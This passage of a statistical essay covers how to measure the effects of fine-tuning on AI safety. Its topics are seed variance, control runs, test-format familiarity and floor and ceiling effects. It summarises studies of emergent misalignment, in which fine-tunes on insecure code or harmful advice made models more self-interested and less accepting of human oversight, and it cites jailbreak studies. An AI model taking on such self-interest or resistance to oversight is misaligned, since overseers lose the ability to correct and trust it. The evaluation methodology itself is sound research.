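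If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between one run with the ingredient and one without has a standard error of at least $\sqrt{2}\times 3$, or 4.2 points. In the 400-prompt example, if the ingredient had no effect, the standard error of this difference would be 4.9 points with one answer per prompt and 4.3 with ten.

An ordinary paired test doesn't account for this, and gives standard errors of 2.5 points with one answer per prompt and 0.8 with ten. If each seed shifts all the prompts about equally, the test would show a significant difference 32% of the time with one answer and 72% of the time with ten, even though the ingredient has no effect. The two models do differ in these cases, and better measurement makes the difference easier to detect, but it is a mistake to attribute that difference to the ingredient.

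Only more runs reduce this error. The table assumes that the developer measures every model perfectly and observes a standard deviation of 3 points between runs.

| Runs per arm | Standard error | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 points | no test possible |
| 2 | 3.0 points | 12.9 points |
| 3 | 2.4 points | 6.8 points |
| 5 | 1.9 points | 4.4 points |
| 10 | 1.3 points | 2.8 points |

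The last column falls faster than the standard error because the developer has to estimate the variation from the runs, and two or three runs give a very poor estimate. The developer would need about seven runs per arm, or fourteen fine-tunes in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect.

### How much runs differ in practice

Changing only the random seed used in fine-tuning can move a safety score by several points. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on two harmless datasets, using five seeds for each combination, and tested each resulting model on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. If the scores varied only because each model's answers were sampled once per request, the highest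 and lowest of five such scores would differ by less than five points on average, so sampling noise probably explains only part of the gap.

Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in all four combinations, so that conclusion did not depend on the random seed. The seed did affect conclusions about smaller differences. For example, a higher temperature made the Llama models more harmful on average, but Fraser and colleagues note that researchers who did only one run might have concluded otherwise.

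*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* shows how hard it is to estimate run-to-run variation from only a few runs. Three runs of one recipe scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a test of reasoning in Greek, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 95% interval for the true standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Even if the true value were 4.4, the team would have needed about 11 runs per arm for a 90% chance of detecting its largest effect, and about 40 for an effect half that size. Discovering this variation overturned five conclusions the team had already written down.

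Other measures from the same three runs varied by different amounts. The typical length of the model's reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words, while the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. A developer therefore can't measure the variation in one score and assume it applies to another.

A significant result can also disappear when a model is retrained with new seeds. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a larger training set improved a model's score, and the interval for the improvement excluded zero. When the team retrained with three new seeds, the best training-set size was different for each seed.

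Emergent misalignment seems to vary in the same way. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* compares fine-tunes on insecure and secure code in twelve open models, with two seeds for each. Two models became significantly more misaligned on both seeds, and three on only one:

| Extra misalignment from insecure code (0–10 scale) | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
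| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The estimates from the two seeds differ by about 0.85 on average, nearly half the average effect. But both estimates are positive in all five models. Three results are mixed because only one estimate happened to cross the threshold, not because misalignment was present on one seed and absent on the other.

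Some of the apparent variation between runs is generation noise. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had learned the training data at least as well as the other but was better aligned. The largest difference in alignment within these pairs shrank steadily as they enlarged the evaluation. A developer estimating $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2$ should therefore subtract the part due to sampling answers, $\sigma^2/(nK)$, from the variance of the runs' average scores.

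### Retraining on identical data

Schröder, whose exam of base-model failures had exaggerated the effect of the first round of training, also tested how much a new seed changes the results. For each of the four final models, Schröder retrained the base model on that model's own training set with a new seed, then compared the two models on the fresh exam of 2,340 programs.

| Training set | Only the new run right | Only the original right | Change in accuracy |
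|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 57 | +1.3 points |
| 2 | 70 | 56 | +0.6 points |
| 3 | 48 | 56 | −0.3 points |
| 4 | 35 | 55 | −0.9 points |

The original and retrained models in each pair were trained on exactly the same data, and average accuracy was nearly the same, at 16.7% for the originals and 16.9% for the retrained models. Yet the first retrained model beat its original on a one-sided sign test ($p = 0.0077$), and the fourth did worse than its original, with a p-value of about 0.02 if tested in the opposite direction.

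The sign test treats every changed item as an independent coin toss. With about 116 changed items per pair, wins and losses would then typically differ by about 11. They typically differed by about 20, so changing the seed seems to have moved groups of items in the same direction. Clustering by program template may explain some of this.

These results changed how Schröder read the study's main comparison, which tested the final models, trained on programs chosen by successive improved models, against models trained on the same amount of data chosen by the base model. The final models won by 129 items to 81, 122 to 94, 119 to 80 and 136 to 56. Each result would pass the sign test, but Schröder did not count them as evidence for the procedure because a new seed alone could produce a significant split. The average advantage was 2.1 points, with an interval of 0.2 to 4.0 allowing only for the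 choice of templates, and −0.2 to 4.6 allowing also for differences between runs.

Schröder also points out that four runs are too few to establish an effect by direction alone. Even if all four favour a method, the one-sided p-value is 1/16, or 0.0625. Reaching the 5% level with a unanimous result takes at least five runs.

A study of safety training found much less change on individual prompts. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), Chang, Kuo and colleagues gave 75 small base models the same safety training with two seeds each, then tested them on 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. After correcting for sampling noise, they found that the failure rates of two models that differed only in the safety-training seed correlated at 0.984.

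The two findings are compatible. Chang and colleagues averaged 20 answers per prompt, whereas Schröder took one answer at temperature zero, where borderline items flip easily. A shift that all prompts share also does not lower the correlation. In the same 150 models, the safety-training seed accounted for 19% of the variance in the average failure rate, with an interval from 11% to 37%. The seed hardly changed which jailbreaks worked best, but it changed how often they worked overall, and adding prompts cannot reduce that part of the error.

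### Kaplan's design

Kaplan combined several of these checks in one study. Kaplan fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions with answers. The control fine-tune used only correct answers. For the other fine-tunes, Kaplan replaced a share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones, from 1% to 100% for Qwen and from 75% to 100% for Llama. Each larger share included all the harmful answers from the smaller ones. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same, so only the harmful share changed.

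The models then answered questions about self-interest (whether they turn down resources and influence they do not need), acceptance of human oversight, and harmful requests. For the null test, each of 40 arms (a model with particular settings) answered every question twice. The 95% interval for the difference between the two sets of answers excluded zero in two arms for self-interest, one for oversight, and none for harmful requests. Chance would produce about 6 such results in 120 comparisons, and there were only 3, so the intervals were wide enough to account for generation noise.

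Kaplan also worked out the sources of noise in a comparison. Grading the same answers twice gave the grader's share. Subtracting that from the variability in the null test gave the share due to the models' randomness, and the remainder reflected real differences in the effect between questions. In six comparisons on self-interest, the models' randomness accounted for 73–96% of the variability and differences between questions for 0–25%. More questions would therefore have improved precision far more than a better grader. But each comparison was between two existing models, so none of the shares includes variation between training runs.

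To check how much results vary between training runs, Kaplan repeated three fine-tunes with a new seed. With reasoning on, the two Qwen models trained on 75% harmful answers were 1.2 and 2.3 points less aligned on self-interest than the control. The two trained on 100% harmful answers were 12.1 and 12.4 points less aligned. The runs in each pair agree closely, but two pairs are too few to rule out a standard deviation of up to about 3.6 points. Kaplan also trained only one medical control for each model, so an unusual control run would have shifted that model's results for every harmful share in the same direction.

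Seeds mattered more when Kaplan measured traits from the models' internal activations. For some traits, readings from two seeds differed by about 20% of the full effect of harmful training, while resampling the test prompts changed the readings by only 1–3%. An error bar based on the prompts would have left out nearly all of the uncertainty for those traits.

When a comparison showed no clear change, Kaplan reported an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval. For Qwen trained on 75% harmful answers, with reasoning on, the bound was ±3 points with one seed and ±4.3 with the other. Ideally, an evaluator decides beforehand how large a change would matter, but Kaplan did not.

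A bound also applies only to the claim its standard error was calculated for. Suppose a treated model and a control show no difference in the 400-prompt example with ten answers per prompt. The 90% interval for the difference between those two models extends 1.3 points either side of zero. If training runs vary by 3 points, the interval for the effect of the training method extends about 7 points either side.

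The servers that run the models can also add differences. The unmodified Qwen's readings varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, which is as large as the smaller equivalence bound. Kaplan therefore recommends running all the models in a comparison on the same server.

### What the control removes

The control mattered most for harmful requests. Training on correct medical advice alone cut refusals by 19 points on Llama, and by 31 points on Qwen with reasoning off. A developer who compared the harmful fine-tunes only with the original models would have attributed this loss to the harmful advice too. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, and each used one fine-tune and 35 requests, with a standard error of about 7 points for Llama and 8 for Qwen. The exact sizes of the drops are uncertain, but both are well outside generation noise.

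The control made no such difference on self-interest, where correct advice did not make either model less aligned. Developers therefore need to check the control on every behaviour they report.

A control can reverse a conclusion. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on insecure code and collected 400 answers per model to eight unrelated questions. The original model gave no misaligned answers, while the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time. On a before-and-after comparison, insecure code appears to have caused broad misalignment. But models trained on the same code, presented as teaching material, gave misaligned answers 4.5–8.0% of the time, so the apparent effect could not be due to the bad intent implied by the insecure-code examples.

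A control run accounts only for the effects it shares with the intervention. Fraser and colleagues trained a Llama model on its own answers to the questions in each dataset. The resulting model was much less harmful than one trained on the datasets' human-written answers, even though those answers were also harmless. Both runs used the same fine-tuning mechanics, so the new content or style of the human answers probably caused most of the damage. To isolate the effect of harmful content, a developer should therefore use a control with harmless answers that are as unfamiliar to the model as the harmful ones. The match may still be imperfect. For Kaplan's second topic, financial advice, a different model wrote the prudent answers, so they may have differed from the imprudent ones in style as well as prudence.

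### Learning the format of the test

Fine-tuning can raise a score by making the model familiar with the kind of task in the test. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (March 2026), Wang and Heckel examined models that other teams had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. The published scores for the fine-tuned versions of one 7-billion-parameter model were an average of 27 points higher than the original's.

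Wang and Heckel then gave every model the same short preparation. The models first did reinforcement learning on one solved example, which taught them the format. They then trained on the benchmark's questions without the answers, and were rewarded for giving whichever answer they gave most often. Afterwards, the average gap almost disappeared, though models that had been trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, kept an advantage.

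Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task, but their evidence has two weaknesses. The 27-point gap is calculated from scores in the original papers, so differences in how the teams ran the test may have contributed to it. The preparation is also a form of training, and may have taught the original model some of the skill that the fine-tuned models already had. Scores were nearly the same on a held-out half of one benchmark as on the half used for practice, which is evidence against memorization of the questions but not against real learning.

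A larger study supports the idea of preparing every model equally. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. The average agreement between the benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, where 1 means identical order.

These studies measured capability, but safety training could teach a model the test's format in the same way. If the training examples look like the test prompts, the model may learn to refuse requests in that style but still comply when a user words the same request differently. Comparing it with a control model trained on examples in the same format removes this advantage, because both models were trained on that format.

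More training runs would not remove an error caused by the answer format. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, all 12 fine-tuned models scored worse than the original on commonsense questions, by 3.0 points. When the team asked the same questions with a more tightly constrained answer format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. The original loss was repeatable, but it came from how the models expressed their answers.

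### What one run can support

Published studies use few training runs, mainly because of cost. Like *EMERGE*, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) relies on single training runs for most results, on the grounds that testing a model many times is much cheaper than retraining it. As a check, it repeats the final fine-tuning for one set of models, but the repeats start from the same partly trained model, so they don't capture any variation from the earlier training. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) and Nadaf's main experiment use three seeds, and Fraser and colleagues use five.

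The cost argument holds only up to a point. In the 400-prompt example, if runs vary by 3 points, two runs per arm with one answer per prompt give a standard error of 3.5 points. One run per arm with unlimited answers gives 4.2. For a fixed budget, and ignoring seed effects on single prompts, the best number of answers per model is

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{train}}}{C_{\text{answer}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}}$$

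where the two $C$ terms are the costs of one training run and one answer. If a fine-tune costs as much as 10,000 answers, this gives about 1,200 answers, or three per prompt. A developer with money left after that should spend it on another run.

Using the same seed for the treated and control models may not reduce the variation between runs by much. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed. After safety training, the resulting models agreed on jailbreaks barely more than models from different seeds did, because small differences in GPU arithmetic had made the runs diverge. Short fine-tunes may diverge less, but the developer would need repeated runs to find out.

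A developer who can do only one run can still use earlier experiments to judge the result. If previous fine-tunes of the same model varied by about 3 points on the same test, a 5-point difference between a treated model and its control is weak evidence about the method. A 30-point difference would be hard to attribute to the seed, and so would the rise in misalignment on gender-equality prompts in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*. This reasoning is less reliable if training occasionally goes badly wrong, as may have happened in the Greek run that scored 68.7.

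Single runs can also support a claim about an average over many training sets. *EMERGE* pairs twelve of its training sets with controls. If the standard deviation between runs is 3 points, each effect has a standard error of at least 4.2 points, but seed noise contributes only about 1.2 points to the standard error of their average. The study therefore provides stronger evidence about the general effect of such training than about which training set does the most harm.

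One run is enough to show that a method can produce a behaviour, provided the control does not also show it, but it is poor evidence that the method is safe. If training went wrong with half of all seeds, a single run would miss the problem half the time. The bound for tests with no failures applies to training runs as well as to answers, so three clean runs are still compatible with a method that goes wrong up to 63% of the time, and ten clean runs with one that goes wrong up to 26% of the time.

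## When the scale has no room left

With enough prompts, answers and training runs, a developer can show that training changed a score. To say that training had a larger effect on one model or topic than on another, the developer also has to assume that a one-point change reflects the same size of effect everywhere on the scale. That assumption is weakest near 0% and 100%.

Suppose training lowers the failure rate from 20% to 10% on one set of prompts and from 4% to 2% on another.

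| Measure of change | From 20% to 10% | From 4% to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | −10 | −2 |
| After rate divided by before rate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Log-odds | −0.81 | −0.71 |

The log-odds of a failure rate $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. They have no upper or lower limit, so they stretch out the ends of the percentage scale. Measured in percentage points, the training helped the first set five times as much as the second. Measured as a ratio, it helped both equally, and in log-odds it helped the first set slightly more.

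All three descriptions are correct. Percentage points are the natural choice for counting harm, because they translate directly into 10,000 fewer failures per 100,000 requests of the first kind and 2,000 fewer per 100,000 of the second. There is no equally obvious choice for measuring how strongly training changed the model's underlying tendency.

Whether training had a different effect on two kinds of prompts can depend on the scale. In the earlier example, failures fell from 37.5% to 30% on fraud prompts and from 12.5% to 10% on hacking prompts. The drop was 5 percentage points larger on fraud, and a developer would need about 3,100 prompts to detect that difference. On a ratio scale there is no difference, because both rates fell by a fifth.

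### Which comparisons survive a change of scale

Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment in which people recall items after 5 or 20 seconds, and recall drops more in one condition than in the other. The larger drop doesn't establish that people forget faster in that condition, because forgetting is a loss of stored information, and nobody knows exactly how stored information translates into the probability of recall. Loftus drew four possible curves for that relationship. With two of them, people forgot faster in the condition with the larger drop. With the third they forgot equally fast in both conditions, and with the fourth they forgot more slowly in the condition with the larger drop.

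Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, borrow an everyday example from Loftus. On a 100 km trip, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. They regard floor and ceiling effects as one symptom of this wider problem, which can also occur in the middle of a scale. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, warn of the same problem with yes-or-no outcomes and bounded scales.

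If training makes one model better and another worse, that stays true on every scale that keeps the scores in the same order. The same is true if two models swap places, or start with equal scores and end with different ones. Loftus calls these crossover interactions, and they are the only interactions that hold on every such scale.

*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* reports that training on animal-breeding examples raised misalignment on gender-equality prompts from 0.6% to 34.4% for Qwen3-4B, and from 3.4% to 51.1% for Llama-3-8B. Llama's rate rose more in percentage points (47.7 against 33.8), but Qwen's rose more in log-odds (4.5 against 3.4), so which model worsened more depends on the scale. Qwen's log-odds figure is also imprecise, because its starting rate of 0.6% is only about six answers out of 1,000.

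Training on descriptions of risky behaviour, such as animals jumping off cliffs, had opposite effects on two models tested with the same prompts. Misalignment rose from 0.6% to 1.5% for Qwen3-4B and fell from 3.4% to 0.9% for Llama-3-8B. Changing the scale cannot remove this difference in direction, although Qwen's rise, from about 6 misaligned answers to 15, is close to what chance could produce.

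### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Kaplan found a case in which the starting score matters. Qwen3.5-9B can reason before it answers, so Kaplan tested the same fine-tuned weights with reasoning on and off. Training on 75% harmful medical advice lowered the share of aligned answers about self-interest by 1.2 points with reasoning on and by 30.4 points with it off.

With reasoning on, the control was already close to the top of the scale. Converting the percentages to log-odds allows for this:

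| Harmful share, reasoning | Control aligned | Harmful fine-tune aligned | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, on | 96.6% | 95.4% | −1.2 | −0.31 |
| 75%, off | 87.8% | 57.4% | −30.4 | −1.68 |
| 100%, on | 96.6% | 84.5% | −12.1 | −1.65 |
| 100%, off | 87.8% | 44.8% | −42.9 | −2.18 |

At 75% harmful, the drop with reasoning off was 25 times as large as the drop with reasoning on in percentage points, but only about five times as large in log-odds. The scale therefore explains only part of the gap. If the log-odds had shifted by 1.68 with reasoning on, as they did with reasoning off, the aligned share would have dropped to about 84%, 12 points below the control. Kaplan's test could detect a drop of about 3 points there, and differences between servers added at most about 3 more, so it would very probably have detected a 12-point drop. At 100% harmful, the two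 log-odds changes are much closer, and the scale could explain most of the gap.

Kaplan also concludes that a ceiling explains only part of the effect. Reasoning made every model more aligned, including the control, which left less room for differences to show. But Kaplan argues that a 30-point drop is far larger than a ceiling could mask. This argument also depends on the scale. The score fell in both modes, with no crossover, so some scale would make the two falls equal. That scale would have to treat a fall of 1.2 points from 96.6% as equal to a fall of 30.4 points from 87.8%, which would make it far steeper near the top than log-odds.

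The medical questions provide better evidence. The control gave no harmful answers in either mode, while the 75% fine-tune gave harmful answers to 2% of questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off. If the two modes have equal rates in the control and different rates in the fine-tune, the gap between them has grown on any scale. However, the true control rates may have differed slightly between modes, because no harmful answers to 240 questions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%.

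Kaplan suggests two other explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also restore some of the effect of the developer's original safety training. In an exploratory test with no reasoning, the 75% fine-tune was 23 points below the control. The gap was 15 points after 256 tokens of meaningless filler and 5 points after 256 tokens of the model's own reasoning. The content of the reasoning therefore seems to matter, though Kaplan is less sure that the filler had any effect.

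The choice of scale changes Kaplan's results on the length of reasoning even more. For the 100% fine-tune, the drop shrank from 39.8 points with no reasoning to 16.9 points with up to 4,096 tokens, so reasoning appears to hide more than half of it. In log-odds, the drop was 1.91 without reasoning and 2.00 with it, so on this scale reasoning hid none of it. For the 75% fine-tune, 256 tokens of reasoning hid about four-fifths of the drop in points but a little under half in log-odds. The log-odds figures are rough because they are converted from averages over questions and depend on few misaligned answers near the ceiling.

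A test near the ceiling can also look more precise than it is. Kaplan's self-interest test could detect a drop as small as 3.2 points with reasoning on at 75% harmful, and 8.0 points with reasoning off at 25% harmful. In log-odds, those drops are about 0.70 and 0.60, so the test was slightly less sensitive with reasoning on. Kaplan's bound of about 3 points on any undetected change also looks tight, but misaligned answers could have nearly doubled, from 3.4% to 6.3%, without exceeding it.

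### Questions that could move only one way

Floors and ceilings affect single questions even more than averages. When Cacioli compared model versions question by question, he had to leave out 52% of the questions for the Llama pair and 67% for the Qwen pair, because each version got them right every time or wrong every time. Accuracy on some of these questions may still have changed, since a rise from 1% to 10% can easily go undetected in ten answers.

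Among the remaining questions, low scores tended to rise and high scores tended to fall. Llama 3 had answered 454 of these questions correctly at most 20% of the time. Llama 3.1 did reliably better on 163 of them and worse on none. Of the 187 questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly at least 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 did worse on 105 and better on none. The pattern was stronger for Qwen, where more than 80% of the questions in each group changed.

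A question with no correct answers before an update can only improve, and one with ten out of ten can only get worse. Gains on hard questions and losses on easy ones therefore don't by themselves show that the updates taught the models the hard questions at the expense of the easy ones. The exclusion rule strengthens the pattern. Qwen 2.5 got 1,716 questions either always right or always wrong. Cacioli removed 1,348 of them because Qwen 3 also scored 0% or 100%. The other 368 stayed in because their scores had moved, and they make up 56% of the Qwen questions in the analysis. For Llama the figure is 382 of 952, or 40%.

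Random error in the scores explains little here, since Cacioli's reliabilities were between 0.97 and 0.996. The models really answered many questions differently, which causes regression to the mean even without random error, as it did on Schröder's exams.

Cacioli accepts that regression to the mean explains why the changes varied with starting accuracy, but argues that it doesn't explain why Llama declined in physics and Qwen in law, since it takes no account of subject. This argument isn't quite conclusive, because if Llama 3 had been unusually good at physics and Qwen 2.5 unusually good at law, regression alone would tend to lower their scores in those subjects.

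### Separating the pattern from noise

With a noisier test, low starting scores would rise and high ones would fall even if the model had not changed, because the before score is part of the change score. Statisticians call this mathematical coupling.

Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022), in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, discuss the problem in studies of stroke patients, where those with the worst impairments seem to recover most. If $q$ is the standard deviation of the after scores divided by that of the before scores, and $r$ is the correlation between them, then

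$$\mathrm{corr}(\text{before},\ \text{change}) = \frac{qr-1}{\sqrt{1+q^2-2qr}}$$

If the before and after scores are unrelated and have equal spreads, the correlation between the before score and the change is −0.71. A developer should therefore compare an observed correlation with the value expected from noise, not with zero.

In 1962 Oldham proposed correlating the change with the average of the before and after scores instead. This correlation is zero whenever the two sets of scores are equally spread out. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, point out that it describes how change relates to the midpoint, not to the starting value. In their simulations a correction by Blomqvist worked better, provided they knew the size of the measurement error. If $b$ is the slope from regressing the change on the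 before score and $\rho$ is the reliability of the before score, the corrected slope is

$$b_{\text{true}} = \frac{b + (1-\rho)}{\rho}$$

| 400-prompt example | Model unchanged | Every rate cut by a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Before score and change, one answer | −0.58 | −0.64 |
| Before score and change, ten answers | −0.29 | −0.56 |
| Oldham's correlation, one answer | 0 | −0.08 |
| Oldham's correlation, ten answers | 0 | −0.29 |
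| Blomqvist's slope, any number of answers | 0 | −0.20 |

With one answer per prompt, the simple correlation hardly distinguishes a working intervention from no intervention. Blomqvist's slope is exactly right because every failure rate fell by a fifth. If the developer already knows the reliability, the slope's standard error is about 0.13 with one answer per prompt and 0.03 with ten.

Oldham's method is particularly weak with yes-or-no scores. If each prompt has one answer, the average determines the variance, which drops here from $0.25 \times 0.75$ to $0.20 \times 0.80$. The correlation of −0.08 therefore shows only that the average fell, not which prompts improved. Goldsmith and colleagues also note that the method cannot rule out a ceiling effect.

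Even after the noise is removed, the result depends on the choice of scale. A slope of −0.20 means that the worst prompts improved most in points, but on a ratio scale every prompt improved equally. Goldsmith and colleagues chose between such descriptions by testing how well each predicted recovery in patients left out of the fit. In three stroke datasets, a model in which patients recover a fixed proportion of their impairment predicted better than one in which they all gain the same amount up to a ceiling. A developer could fit models with a constant change in points, ratio or log-odds to half of the prompts and see which best predicts the other half. This would show which description is simplest, but not that the others are wrong.

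### Ways to make more room

If a model fails a test 0% of the time both before and after training, no formula can recover a change from those results, because many pairs of underlying failure rates could have produced them. Log-odds are infinite at 0%, so analysts often add half a failure and half a success before converting. No failures in 10 answers then gives log-odds of −3.0, and no failures in 100 gives −5.3. If the developer used 10 answers before training and 100 after, an unchanged model would seem to have improved greatly. The same problem arises at 100%.

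The most direct remedy is to use prompts on which the model sometimes fails. Detecting a fall from 20% to 10% takes about 200 independent answers from each model, compared with about 1,140 for a fall from 4% to 2%. Kaplan recommends questions on which the model's initial score is away from both ends of the scale. This approach assumes that training affects borderline requests in much the same way as the requests that matter most, which may not be true for rare and dangerous ones. The developer also needs a fresh baseline after choosing the prompts, because of regression to the mean.

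Item response models put prompts of different difficulty on one scale. A common version gives the probability of failure on prompt $i$ as

$$P_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta-b_i)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's general tendency to fail, $b_i$ is the level of that tendency at which prompt $i$ fails half the time, and $a_i$ is how sharply the probability of failure rises around that level. The developer estimates the change in $\theta$, so a small change in failure rate on a prompt that almost always or almost never fails can count as much as a large change on one that fails about half the time.

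Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted models of this kind to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. Three factors, which they interpret as refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained most of the differences between the language models. For several benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen prompts were enough to estimate a model's score. Detecting the effect of a mild fine-tune would probably take many more, because two versions of one model usually differ much less than the 192 models do from one another.

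Multiple-choice tests have a higher floor because a model can get some answers right by guessing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) accounts for this by replacing the log-odds of a score $B$ with $\ln\frac{B-c}{1-B}$, where $c$ is the guessing rate. With four options and a guessing rate of 25%, a rise from 30% to 35% is nearly three times as large on this scale as a rise from 60% to 65%. The formula is undefined for scores at or below the guessing rate.

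These models assume that training shifts $\theta$ but does not change any prompt's $a_i$ or $b_i$. This assumption can fail badly. In Cacioli's results, hundreds of questions moved in opposite directions between versions, and an item response model with a single $\theta$ would reduce all that movement to one small improvement.

Graded scores can reveal differences that a yes-or-no verdict misses, such as an answer that remains acceptable but becomes more self-serving. They help only if the scores vary across the scale. Kaplan had another grader rate answers from 1 to 7, but with reasoning on, 97% of the control's answers scored 7. The 75% fine-tune scored only 0.02 lower, even though the same weights scored 1.74 lower with reasoning off.

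Averaging grades also assumes that a drop from 7 to 6 means as much as a drop from 4 to 3. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) gives reason for caution because it found that language-model graders' scores changed with the design of the rating scale, most of all for toxicity.

With graded scores, a developer can check whether a ceiling explains a result by repeating the analysis on cases away from the top of the scale. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) does this in a study of how earlier scores influence graders. Scores fell more near the top of the five-point scale, as expected if a ceiling were responsible. But they also fell in 50 of the 60 cases away from the top, by 0.23 points on average across all 60, so a ceiling could not fully explain the result.

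Likelihoods avoid the floor in a different way. Instead of waiting for a model to produce a bad answer, the developer supplies one and calculates how probable the model finds it. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, did this with one aligned and one misaligned answer to each of 69 prompts. For an answer $y$ of $|y|$ tokens to a prompt $x$, they calculated the average log-probability per token,

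$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

and subtracted the aligned answer's value from the misaligned answer's. They then measured how much fine-tuning changed this difference. A model that never produces the misaligned answer in testing still gives it some probability, so the measure can detect movement where the failure rate stays at zero. It also has no generation noise.

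On ten validation prompts, a likelihood measure showed that models fine-tuned on harmful medical, financial and sports advice shifted towards the misaligned answers by 0.290, 0.296 and 0.290 per token, respectively. On a separate set of 168 prompts, the models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. The likelihood measure detected the general effect but barely separated the financial model from the other two, though the different prompts may explain some of that. Haseeb and Tahir warn that the measure does not directly estimate how often a model misbehaves.

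A shift of 0.29 per token cannot be converted into a failure rate, because it is a change in the relative probability of two particular texts among countless possible answers. If both answers are 100 tokens long, the shift multiplies the odds of one exact text against the other by $e^{29}$, or about four trillion. The result also depends on who wrote the texts. The medical model wrote both answers in every pair, so the measure may partly reflect how closely each model's writing resembles the medical model's. A developer who uses this method has to assume that the chosen answers represent the behaviour in question, and should check that assumption on prompts where the model sometimes fails.
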